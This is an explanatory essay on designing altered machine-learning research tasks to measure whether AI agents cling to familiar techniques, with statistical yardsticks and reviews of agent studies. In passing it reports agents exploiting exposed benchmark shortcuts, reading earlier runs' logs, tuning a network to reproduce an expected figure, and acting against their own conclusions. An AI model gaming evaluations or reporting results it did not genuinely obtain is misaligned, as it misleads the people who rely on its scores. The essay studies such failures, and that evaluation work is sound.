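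Their results also show how an irrelevant obstacle can largely determine the scores. In random search, 56% of trials ran out of memory. If the reference solution in an altered task used more memory than the familiar technique, agents might return to that technique because the alternative kept crashing. Designers should therefore compare crash rates and running times as well as scores.

Rowstron and Chadha included a hand-built optimizer in their materials test as a sanity check. They wrote it with a full understanding of the problem, so it is a good reference solution but not a measure of how hard the problem is for a searcher that starts from nothing.

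#### When the alteration demands a new skill

Random search can miss difficulty that comes from reading instructions, writing code or counting, because it does none of these. In a debate about analogical reasoning, for example, critics gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and took the poor results as a sign that the models depended on familiar material. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting positions in a list, which language models did badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to find the letters' positions.

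*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used a comprehension check like Wu and colleagues' question about base 9, asking which letter comes directly before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. This check is useful, but a model could pass it and still lose count when a puzzle skips a letter. On the puzzles themselves, people did better on average than every GPT model tested.

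An altered machine learning task can leave it unclear why an agent kept the well-known technique. If an agent has to rewrite the network to drop batch normalization, it may keep it because the rewrite is difficult. The designers can put a switch for each kind of normalization in the starter code of both the original and altered versions. In a separate trial, they can also tell the agent which setting to use and see whether it can make the change.

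### Make a change that should do nothing

The fifth check is a placebo. Making the altered version may involve regrouping files, saving images again or renumbering classes, and any of these could accidentally harm training results. The designers should make a third version that goes through the same process but leaves the technique's effect intact. If the real alteration sorts examples into files by class, the placebo can sort them by odd or even serial number. Training results on the placebo should match those on the standard version.

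Two versions can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose that three runs of each version differ by 0.3 points on average. With the usual half-point variation between runs, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to +1.2 points, so a true difference of one point is still plausible. Knopov and Shvai instead use an equivalence test. The designers decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and accept the versions as equal only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. For an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no difference, the test needs about 18 runs per version with a half-point margin, or six with a one-point margin.

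A technique meant to be useless needs the same test, since its effect in the altered version should be close to zero. Knopov had learned from an earlier study, with two runs per method, how many runs this test can require. The methods differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin was 0.01, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. Even if the methods were identical, settling the question would have taken about 12 runs per method.

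A placebo can also be a harmless feature for the agent to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* has a control scene with three movable balls and a decorative grey tile that doesn't affect how they move. Similarly, a machine learning task could include an unusual but harmless setting in the starter code of both versions. If an agent blames this setting for the poor results without testing it, the agent is guessing.

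### Remove the clues

The last check is to search everything the agent can read for hints that the technique fails. A folder called "bn_fails", a comment explaining why shuffling is off, or a log from the designers' own runs would let the agent drop the technique without running an experiment. Such a leak would inflate the score, as it does in an ordinary benchmark, and would also make the agent look unusually responsive to evidence.

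Rowstron and Chadha encountered this with their main benchmark. Their system, Albert, is a team of language model agents that propose hypotheses and choose and run experiments. They placed it in five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules that differed from those on Earth. Albert had up to 24 hours to find the rules by experiment, using three to six simulated instruments.

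In early runs, some agents could see old logs or shared folders, and tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence and the setup didn't block access to them. But the runs were no longer independent, and a high score could come from an earlier run's discoveries. Rowstron and Chadha now isolate each run and restrict what agents can remember. In the materials test, some agents could pass on general advice, such as to repeat promising measurements, but a filter removed exact values.

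The published scores still need some care, because each counts the best of three runs, ignores partly correct rules and doesn't penalise invented ones. Since only the best run counts, a leak in one run can decide the score for a whole world. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two, while neither found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics.

The problem is common. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence that agents exploited exposed shortcuts in 67% of the records from one science benchmark and in two-thirds of the tasks in another, AutoLab. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to discover an efficient way to sort numbers. It wrote down the best published design, with no sign of a search, and got full marks.

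Shao and colleagues count a score as misleading only if the environment exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the score rose as a result. They measure the increase by comparing scores on the same task with and without the shortcut. Where they could make this comparison, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 points, apparently on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

Some leaks are hard to spot. Zhu and colleagues describe a programming benchmark that left the correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where an agent's program could read them. For an altered research task, each run should start in a new container with empty memory, no version history and no network access. The designers should also compare the original and altered versions file by file, including names, sizes and dates, to confirm that they differ only where necessary.

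Finally, the forecasts that reveal known exceptions can also reveal leaks. A language model that sees everything an agent could read before its first experiment, except the data, should be right only about half the time when it predicts whether the technique will work. If it forecasts one randomly chosen version from each of 40 separate pairs of tasks, it would get 26 or more right by luck only about 4% of the time. A score that high means something in the names, comments or instructions reveals the alteration.

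## Running the agents and measuring persistence

Once both versions pass their checks, designers can run agents on them and record how long each agent keeps using the familiar technique. Psychologists have studied the same kind of persistence in people since the 1940s, and most of the measures below have counterparts in their experiments.

### Water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a study of people solving puzzles with three water jars. In one puzzle, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the biggest jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice, since 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Several more puzzles have the same kind of solution. The next has jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18. The long method still works, but 15 + 3 is much shorter. Shulman (1951) reports in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization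 in Problem Solving* that in one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two puzzles with such a shortcut used the long method.

Luchins also included a puzzle that the long method can't solve. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6, for example, the long method gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives the right answer. These two kinds of puzzle match the two main ways of altering a research task. The long method is unnecessary in the 15 + 3 puzzle, like a useless technique, and fails in the 14 − 8 puzzle, like a harmful one. Shulman saw a weakness in puzzles where the long method is unnecessary. A practised person can apply it in seconds, and looking for a shortcut might take longer, so sticking with it wastes almost no time.

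Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, turned these puzzles into a rigidity score. A person gets one point for each later puzzle answered with the long formula, and one for each puzzle of the 14 − 8 kind that takes more than a minute. They left out anyone who used the long formula correctly on fewer than six practice puzzles, because such people may never have formed the habit.

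The psychologists Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice puzzles from 0 to 40 and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased. A research agent's practice comes from its training data. Designers can't vary the amount directly, but they can compare techniques in which the model has different degrees of confidence.

### Setting up the runs

Every run should start with a fresh agent, with no notes or files from earlier runs. When Qin and colleagues let agents carry code and hypotheses from one task to the next, the agents became more efficient on average, but anchoring on old ideas could cancel the benefit. An agent that had just finished the standard version would also have evidence from its own experiments that batch normalization works, so it could reasonably take longer to abandon the technique in the altered version.

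The instructions, tools, budget and sampling settings should be the same in both versions. The order in which the agent sees its options may matter too. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of equivalent tools and rotated the order of the groups between runs, so that order wouldn't determine which group an agent learned to use first.

Agents vary from run to run, so each version needs several repeats. Suppose batch normalization is in the final submission in 9 of 10 runs on the standard version and 2 of 10 on the altered one. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so ten runs of each are enough to show that the agent responds to its results. Estimating precisely how often it fails to respond takes more runs, because the 95% interval for 2 out of 10 is 6% to 51%, and even for 4 out of 20 it is 8% to 42%.

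Chance also gives different agents different evidence. One might lose 1.8 points on its first try and another 0.1. To compare responses to the same evidence, designers can save a session just after a bad result and resume it several times. Ye did this, changing the reliable tools in some copies and keeping them the same in one.

The log should contain each experiment's code and score, every crash, and everything the agent wrote before and after each run. Designers should look for the technique in the code rather than in the agent's description, since an agent can say it has removed a layer when the layer is still there.

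### Five measures on one log

The log below is invented. The agent works on an altered task in which each normalization batch contains only one class, so batch normalization hurts and group normalization is the reference solution. Each experiment trains a changed network and a new copy of the starter network, which has no normalization, and records the difference in accuracy.

| Experiment | Change to the starter network | Difference in points | Agent's conclusion |
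|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch normalization | −1.0 | Could be noise, so repeat it |
| 2 | Batch normalization, new seed | −1.0 | It hurts here, so try something else |
| 3 | Batch normalization, higher learning rate | −0.8 | Still worse, so switch to group normalization |
| 4 | Group normalization | +0.9 | It helps, so tune it |
| 5 | Group normalization, higher learning rate | +1.2 | Better, so keep tuning it |
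| 6 | Batch normalization, new seed | −1.1 | Worse again, so go back to group normalization |
| 7 | Group normalization, more groups | +1.3 | Best so far, so build on it |
| 8 | Group normalization, weight decay | +1.4 | Better again, so build on it |
| 9 | Batch normalization, weight decay | −0.7 | Worse, so confirm the best network |
| 10 | Group normalization, weight decay, new seed | +1.3 | Confirmed, so submit it |

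Five measures summarize the agent's behaviour:

| Measure | How to count it | In this log |
|---|---|---|
| Tried first | Does the first experiment use the technique? | Yes |
| Experiments before dropping | Experiments with the technique before the agent runs two in a row without it | 3 |
| Returns | Times the technique comes back after the agent has dropped it | 2 |
| Final submission | Does the submitted network use the technique? | No |
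| Agreement | Conclusions that match the agent's next action | 7 of 10 |

This agent used half of its experiments on batch normalization, and with a budget of three experiments it would have had nothing better to submit. Someone who saw only its final submission would not notice this problem.

Some agents will never drop the technique, so the median is a better summary than the average. If three of five runs drop it after 1, 2 and 3 experiments and the other two are still using it after ten, the average is unknown because it depends on when those two would have stopped, but the median is 3.

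An agent that drops a technique may go back to it later, so returns are worth counting separately. Many of Luchins's subjects went back to the long method after the puzzle on which it failed. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test has a related measure. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents’ Executive Function* records a "failure to maintain set" when someone makes a mistake after at least five correct answers in a row under the same rule.

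The agreement measure compares what the agent concluded with what it did next. After experiments 2, 5 and 8, the agent decided to try something else but then tried batch normalization again, so it scored 7 out of 10. That all three lapses led back to batch normalization is more informative than the score, because a careless agent would sometimes have tried other things.

Language models sometimes fail to act on what they have worked out. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, using a formula that favours options with high or uncertain rewards. It reports that the model's written calculations identified the right option 89% of the time, but that the model often failed to choose it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that moved around simple grid worlds, and traced some failures to how the agents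 turned information into action, not to missing information.

### The first try doesn't count

Trying batch normalization first is a good decision in both versions. If the agent is 95% confident that the layer adds 1 point and thinks it otherwise subtracts 1 point, the expected gain is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points. The agent also learns something from either result. Penalizing the first try would reward agents that avoid well-known methods for no reason.

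Card-sorting researchers follow the same principle. A person can't know that the rule has changed until an answer based on the old rule turns out to be wrong. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* therefore doesn't count the first such error as perseverative, the psychologists' word for this kind of persistence. It does count every later error that follows the old rule, even if correct answers come in between. Shulman describes a similar idea from learning theory, the "provisional try", in which an animal bases its first attempt on past experience and lets success or failure decide what happens next.

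"Tried first" is still worth recording, because it shows whether the agent began with the expected habit. An agent that never tries batch normalization cannot persist with it, so designers should exclude that agent from the persistence rates.

### How much persistence is reasonable

Designers can extend the earlier budget calculation to set a standard for judging persistence. It again assumes that the agent is 95% confident the technique raises accuracy by 1 point, that the only alternative is that it lowers accuracy by 1 point, and that each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point. The measured difference between two networks then has a standard deviation *s* of about 0.7 points (0.5 × √2).

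The easiest way to combine several results is with log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. At 95% they are ln(19) = 2.94. A measured difference *d* changes the log-odds by the logarithm of how much likelier *d* is if the technique helps than if it harms. For normally distributed noise this is

((*d* + 1)² − (*d* − 1)²) / 2*s*² = 2*d* / *s*².

Since *s*² is 0.5, each result simply adds 4*d*. A result of −1 subtracts 4:

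| Results so far | Log-odds | Probability that the technique helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 95% |
| One result of −1 | 2.94 − 4 = −1.06 | 26% |
| Two results of −1 | −1.06 − 4 = −5.06 | 0.6% |

One repeat is sensible because a 26% chance is too high to ignore when another comparison takes little compute. After the second bad result, there is almost no reason to run the same comparison again. Designers could count every experiment with the technique as excess once the chance falls below 5%. In the invented log, experiments 3, 6 and 9 count as excess.

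The yardstick depends on the agent's starting confidence. If the agent starts at 99%, one measured difference of −1 lowers the probability that the technique helps to 64%, and a second lowers it to 3%. The actual results matter just as much, because a difference of −0.2 would lower the probability only from 95% to 90%.

It is reasonable to test a useless technique many more times than a harmful one before giving up on it. If the rival hypothesis is that the technique does nothing, a typical measured difference of 0 subtracts only 1 from the log-odds. Three such results bring the probability that the technique works just below 50%, and six bring it below 5%. An agent could therefore reasonably try a useless layer five times, though five similar trials of the harmful layer would be hard to defend.

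The calculation must use only what the agent could have known. The designers know from the start that batch normalization hurts, so comparing the agent with someone who has that knowledge would penalize it for lacking evidence. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes this point about tests in which agents manage a business over a long period. Its reference is a Bayesian decision-maker that sees only what the agent sees. A skill score of 0 means the agent did no better than a policy that ignores the warning signs, and 1 means it matched this reference. *STOCKTAKE* also separately measures how late agents detect a change and whether they act on it once detected.

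#### When the code might have a bug

A bad result can also mean that the agent implemented the technique badly. Suppose that one first implementation in ten has a bug, and that such a bug turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 1 point. The agent's 95% then splits into an 85.5% chance that the technique helps and the code is correct, and a 9.5% chance that the technique would help but the code has a bug. (The calculation ignores the possibility that the technique is harmful and the code is wrong as well.)

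Suppose also that the agent can run a check that catches 80% of bugs, such as trying the same code on a small dataset where batch normalization is known to help. A second check of a different kind catches 80% of the bugs the first one misses.

| What the agent has seen | Helps, code correct | Would help, but there is a bug | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| One result of −1 | 10% | 59% | 31% |
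| Two results of −1 with the same code | under 1% | 65% | 34% |
| The same, then one check finds no bug | under 1% | 27% | 72% |
| The same, then a second check finds no bug | 1% | 7% | 92% |

After one bad result, the most likely explanation is a bug, so an agent that keeps working on batch normalization may be doing what a good engineer would do. But running the same code again can't help much, because a bug and a harmful technique would produce the same result. The odds stay at 1.9 to 1 in favor of a bug however often the agent repeats the experiment. To tell the two apart, the agent has to check the code or write a new implementation.

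Further trials are therefore justified when random variation is still a plausible explanation, or when the agent changes something that could explain the bad results. In the log, experiment 2 tests whether the first result was noise. In experiment 3, the agent raises the learning rate. This is reasonable because networks with batch normalization often benefit from a higher one, although the agent had just said it would try something else. Experiment 6 is the clearest case of persistence because the agent repeats a comparison that had already failed twice and never checks its code.

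An agent can always blame another setting for the technique's failure, so designers should decide in advance which explanations they will accept and how many trials to allow for each. If the technique really lowers the score by 1 point, a measured loss of 10 points is almost impossible by chance, and the agent should look for a bug.

### Reading the logs

Counting an agent's experiments is easy to automate, but a person or another model has to read the log to judge whether the agent used its evidence. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, including chemistry, circuit analysis and machine learning, and examined the reasoning in 626 of the logs.

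Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave each step a label, such as "hypothesis", "test", "evidence" or "judgement". It then drew links between the steps, such as "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis", and had to support each label and link with a quotation from the log. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. For example, evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored by the agent.

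Overall, agents ignored evidence in 68% of logs and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%. The categories most relevant to persistence, as shares of each model's logs, are:

| Category | What it means | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | The agent collects a result and never uses it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | No test follows a hypothesis | 48% | 44% | 72% |
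| Contradiction without repair | Evidence contradicts a hypothesis, and the agent neither revises nor replaces it | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Fixed belief | The agent never revises any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Contrary evidence leads to a new hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |

In one logged example of a contradiction without repair, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its leading candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real data had three. It wrote that the candidate must be wrong, but shortly afterwards it blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the same candidate. In a persistence test, this would count as a disagreement between conclusion and action.

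These percentages count logs that contain a pattern at least once, so they tend to be higher for agents with longer logs. If an agent overlooks 5% of its results, a log with 5 results has a 23% chance of containing an overlooked one, and a log with 20 results has a 64% chance. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls, both ignored evidence and revised its hypotheses in more logs than GPT-OSS-120B.

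The 26% is also a share of all logs, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its first hypothesis because nothing contradicted it. A persistence rate should include only runs in which the technique did badly at least once, and should measure how often the agent used the technique again immediately after a bad result. In the invented log, the agent did this with batch normalization after two of the five bad results.

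Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts review the labels that the model had assigned in 25 logs. The experts agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time, but it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently. For an altered task, two people should label a sample of logs from scratch, without knowing which version of the task each log comes from.

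Even careful readers will disagree about some cases. The study lists holding a hypothesis fixed while adjusting the tests in a table of productive habits, but the accompanying text describes it as a breakdown in which the agent rescues a theory with excuses. Experiment 3 in the invented log is ambiguous in the same way, and readers can tell which description fits only from the agent's stated reason and its later behaviour.

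### Asking agents what they believe

Designers can also ask the agent, before and after each experiment, how likely it thinks the technique is to help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a system called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol to record such beliefs. They used it with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favors for different compounds, and why.

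The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability and a written reason. To change the probability, it has to attach a piece of evidence and state a new figure. The software lets it declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above and refuted only at 20% or below. In the batch normalization example, refuting the hypothesis would take two results of −1, since one would fall just short.

The agent's beliefs moved in both directions. It gave one textbook explanation a 50% chance, then lowered it to 14%. It then proposed a refined version at 58%, which fell to 18%. But every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested its favourites severely enough. The first explanation is quite plausible, since many of these hypotheses combined earlier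 ones that already had support. An altered task could help decide between the two, because its designers know that the agent's confident belief is false.

Recorded beliefs also show whether the agent changes its mind enough. Suppose an agent's confidence in batch normalization goes from 95% to 85% and then to 70% after two results of −1. Its confidence has moved in the right direction, but its log-odds have fallen by only 1.2 and then 0.9, when each result should have lowered them by 4, so the agent is giving the evidence less than a third of its proper weight.

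For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi ran a planning agent three times with the same model and scientific tools but without the protocol. It spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. The agent had no tool for recording beliefs and nobody asked for them, so this doesn't show that it ignored its results. It does suggest that designers will have to ask an agent for its beliefs if they want to see them.

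Asking the agent for probabilities may change its behaviour, however, because an agent that has to state one after every failure may reconsider sooner. A good precaution is to ask in only half the runs and compare the two halves. The questions should cover several techniques so that they don't single out batch normalization.

The answers may not reflect what drives the agent's choices either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) warns that language models can give plausible accounts of their reasoning that have no causal connection to their internal computation. Stated beliefs are therefore best used alongside a record of the agent's actions. If an agent puts batch normalization at 1% and then uses it in its next three experiments, the persistence score should be based on the experiments.

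### When the rule changes without warning

Ye adapted the card-sorting test to agents. In the main experiment, an agent handled 90 scheduling requests in one session, with three groups of tools for looking up free times. Only one group worked at a time, and the tools in the other two returned only a failure message. The working group could change after requests 15, 40 and 65, and the tools' descriptions did not reveal the change. Each model completed 16 sets of sessions, which branched from shared starting points.

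The table shows what happened after request 40. In one branch the working group stayed the same, and in another it changed to a group that had never worked before. The last column counts the sets in which the agent had settled on the old group, meaning it made at least 80% of its calls to that group over the previous five requests.

| Model | Missed the working group, no change | Missed it after the change | Requests completed after the change | Had settled on the old group |
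|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2% | 13% | 87% | 2 of 16 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 6% | 34% | 66% | 12 of 16 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0% | 39% | 60% | 2 of 16 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 19% | 57% | 39% | 10 of 16 |

The branch without a change is needed as a baseline. Gemini-3.5-flash-lite missed the working tools 19% of the time even when nothing had changed, so only the increase from 19% to 57% can be due to the change. For an altered research task, the standard version serves as the baseline.

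Ye counts a return to the old group of tools as perseveration only if the agent had settled on it first. When deepseek-v4-pro had settled on the old group and then missed the new one, it always went back to the old group, and gemini-3.5-flash-lite did so 93% of the time. Mimo-v2.5 missed the new group about as often as deepseek-v4-pro but had rarely settled on anything, so Ye attributes its failures to difficulty forming a habit rather than breaking one.

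Gpt-5.5 behaved differently again, usually calling the working tools along with the others. It therefore completed most requests after the change, even though only about a quarter of its calls went to the working group, which alone would suggest poor adaptation. Similarly, an agent that trains one network with batch normalization and one with group normalization, then submits the better one, spends extra effort but is not misled. Designers should therefore record whether the agent uses the familiar technique alongside an alternative or instead of one.

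Ye scores adaptation by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. A short instruction to reuse whatever had just worked, and to switch groups after a failure, raised gpt-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but hardly changed the other two models' scores. The main runs of a persistence test should leave out this kind of advice, since an agent could pass by following it.

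Ye's tools had neutral descriptions, so any habit came mostly from the session itself, whereas an agent's belief in batch normalization comes from its own training. The tool failures were also much easier to interpret, because a tool outside the working group failed every time. One or two failures therefore justified a switch, while a single bad training run may be noise. Ye proposes making the tools fail only some of the time in future tests. A fair score would then have to allow for a few reasonable retries, as the log-odds calculation does for training runs.

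## What machine learning agents did when familiar methods stopped helping

Ye's agents had to give up habits they had formed earlier in the same session. There is less evidence about habits from a model's training, because no published benchmark appears to break a well-known machine learning technique on purpose. Most benchmarks for research agents reward improvement. *FML-bench* (2026), for example, contains 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, and in each the agent has to improve an established baseline.

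*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a deliberate reversal. Agents received published papers with one results figure missing and had an hour to rerun the experiment and redraw the figure. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote 20 variants of these tasks from ten papers. Half of the variants change what the paper claims, usually to the opposite. In one, Adam, a popular training algorithm, works just as well without its bias correction.

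The correction matters because Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and both start at zero. At the usual settings, the first gradient *g* enters these averages as 0.1*g* and 0.001*g*². Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. The corrected value is 1, so leaving out the correction makes the first step about three times as large as it should be. The original Adam paper reports that this omission makes training unstable at some settings.

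Opus rewrote the paper's text, figure and caption for the variant, but the algorithm still behaves as it did before. An agent that runs a careful experiment could therefore get the original result, which contradicts the figure it has to reproduce. The judging model gives marks for matching that figure, so the agent might lose marks for following its evidence. An altered research task has to reward agents for following their evidence. Falck and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, that beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants, but they never validated the judge on these tasks.

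One of Falck and colleagues' ordinary replications shows what an agent may do when the expected result doesn't appear. Both agents at first failed to train a network to produce regular pulses. GPT-5.5 then chose starting weights and extra training objectives that pushed the network towards the expected behaviour, and picked a saved copy that showed it. Faraday stopped its coding assistant from building the network by hand and found training settings that worked. The task asked for a particular figure, which gave GPT-5.5 a reason to aim for it. Falck and colleagues also chose their examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead.

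### Ten weeks on an unfamiliar network

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides a much longer record. Safdar and Saadeldin gave an unnamed language model about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an image classifier. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time and logging its reasons and results. It kept changes that raised accuracy and had to undo the rest.

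An ordinary vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to let each patch use information from the others. This network had to use attention over channels instead. A channel is a map of where one feature, such as a vertical edge, occurs in the picture, so the network compares features rather than places. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because language models are trained on far more text about attention over patches, so some of the agent's expectations were likely to be wrong.

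One such expectation was that more attention heads would help, as they generally do with patches. Transformers usually split attention into several heads that work in parallel. When the agent tried multiple heads in its third experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 91.08% to 89.95%. It tried them again in experiment 58, in a much better network, and accuracy fell from 96.48% to 96.12%. The agent kept a single head both times.

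Its explanation was that splitting the attention left each head with too little information. If each channel has 64 positions, a single head compares two channels at all 64, while each of four heads compares them at only 16.

By the earlier log-odds calculation, an agent that starts out 95% confident that multiple heads help should drop to 17% after a loss of 1.13 points, and to just under 5% after a further loss of 0.36. One retest was therefore sensible, especially as the network had changed so much in between, but a third attempt would have been hard to justify. The rules made the agent undo any change that failed, so it had to drop the extra heads, but it could have proposed them again in any later experiment.

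#### Was the answer already published?

Safdar and Saadeldin list the single head as a rediscovery, stating that XCiT, a 2021 image model that also attends over channels, uses one head for the same reason. But El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues divide XCiT's channels into several heads, and report that this makes the model easier to train and typically improves its results. Remembering XCiT would have given the agent a reason to use several heads, so its decision to keep one is slightly better evidence that it learned from experiments than Safdar and Saadeldin suggest.

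The two designs also split different things. XCiT's heads each handle a group of channels but still compare them at every position. The closest match in the agent's log seems to be grouped channel attention, which the agent tried twice on a later dataset. The first attempt, which also made the network deeper, lost 0.03 points, and the second lost 0.20. These may count as two more attempts at the same idea, depending on how one defines the technique.

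The log contains two plainer cases of the agent repeating an idea. In experiment 19, it redistributed the network's layers between the four stages and lost 0.56 points. It tried the same distribution in experiment 36 and lost 0.31. It also twice used a single method of dividing up the input at every stage, losing 0.64 points in experiment 18 and 0.30 in experiment 38. The training settings had changed in the meantime, which partly justifies the repeats. Neither idea is a well-known technique, so the repeats probably have more to do with how the agent used its log than with what it remembered from the literature.

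#### When the dataset changed

Standard recipes for training vision transformers include mixup, label smoothing and drop-path. Label smoothing tells the network that a picture is, say, 90% likely to be a cat instead of certain to be one, and drop-path skips random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10 the agent turned all three off and gained accuracy each time. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a network almost four times as large:

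| Technique | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Turning it off gained 0.68 points | Turning it on gained 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing | Turning it off gained 0.13 points | Turning it on gained 0.30 points |
| Drop-path | Turning it off gained 0.46 points | Turning it off lost 0.60 points |

The results in the CIFAR-10 column are encouraging because the agent removed these techniques without being told that they were hurting performance. It later retested mixup at a low strength, which lowered the score by 0.27 points, and left it off.

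On CIFAR-100, the agent began with the settings that had worked on CIFAR-10. Safdar and Saadeldin report that it rechecked them only because a human told it to re-tune training at the new scale, and that it needed several experiments to recover. This is a different kind of persistence, because the agent was relying on its own earlier results rather than on the literature, which would have led it to use all three techniques. An agent that has just seen a technique fail may apply the lesson too widely.

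The reversals are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Network size, dataset and training procedure all changed together. The agent turned off CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, in the same CIFAR-10 experiment as mixup, so turning off either one could explain the gain. It had also restored a little drop-path before it left CIFAR-10, for gains of 0.04 and 0.03 points. Each experiment was a single training run, and under the rules the agent kept any improvement, however small. Shortening the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises at the start of training, gained 0.02 points in experiment 8, and lengthening it gained 0.10 in experiment 27. Differences this small may well be noise.

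#### Writing "pivot" and staying put

In the last stage, on ImageNet, only two of 18 experiments improved the network. The better one compressed the comparison between channels, an idea the agent adapted from a published method, Linformer. Accuracy reached 77.91%, up from 77.65% at the start of the stage. The agent's next five experiments all adjusted the same component, and each reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 0.37 points.

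During this stretch the agent repeatedly wrote that the approach was exhausted. In one note it wrote "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it then proposed another adjustment to the same approach. Only the sixth experiment switched to a different kind of attention, and it lost 0.52 points.

The agent clearly acted against its own conclusions, but this is a weak example of persisting with a failing technique. The compressed attention had helped, and each adjustment to it was new. The agent also had instructions to build on its best network so far, which made small changes the natural choice. This was only one run on one problem, and another run of the same model might have gone quite differently.

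### Findings that somebody planted

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a misleading data analysis instead of waiting for them to produce a finding themselves. The analysis was written as notes from an earlier step. One example gives the share of zeros in the target variable and names the columns that correlate with it. The two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, search through many versions of a program for the best one. Both ran on GPT-5-mini and built models for nine prediction contests.

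Using the analysis should have led the agents to choose worse inputs for their models and score lower, but their scores showed no consistent or significant change. GPT-5 then read AIDE's logs and judged that the agent acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases and that the analysis affected its choice of inputs in about 5%.

The agents had a good reason to ignore the text. Their standard prompts include instructions to avoid exploratory data analysis when drafting, improving or debugging a program, so an agent that followed these instructions would have done so even if the text had been accurate.

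An agent also has much better reason to disregard a planted note than a result of its own. If it thinks a note of unknown origin is 60% likely to be right, the note should multiply the odds of its claim by only 1.5. By the earlier calculation, a one-point loss in the agent's own experiment multiplies the odds that the technique is harmful by about 55. The agent can also repeat its own experiment and check the code, but it may be unable to find out how someone else reached a conclusion. An agent could therefore ignore every planted note and still respond well to its own results.

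*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents also ignored text that was correct and very useful, which is a reason to doubt that AIDE ignored the analysis because it saw that the analysis was wrong. The researchers left complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw in over 90% of attempts that a command would return the complete solution, but used it in fewer than 7%. However, some agents may have regarded the solution as off limits, and these weren't machine learning research tasks.

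Au and colleagues also recorded how agents responded to their failures. When they told ML-Master to tune its settings more thoroughly, it often used a standard search tool with XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data. The installed versions were incompatible, so the program crashed. In one run, ML-Master hit the same error up to 12 times in a row, each time trying another variation of the same approach.

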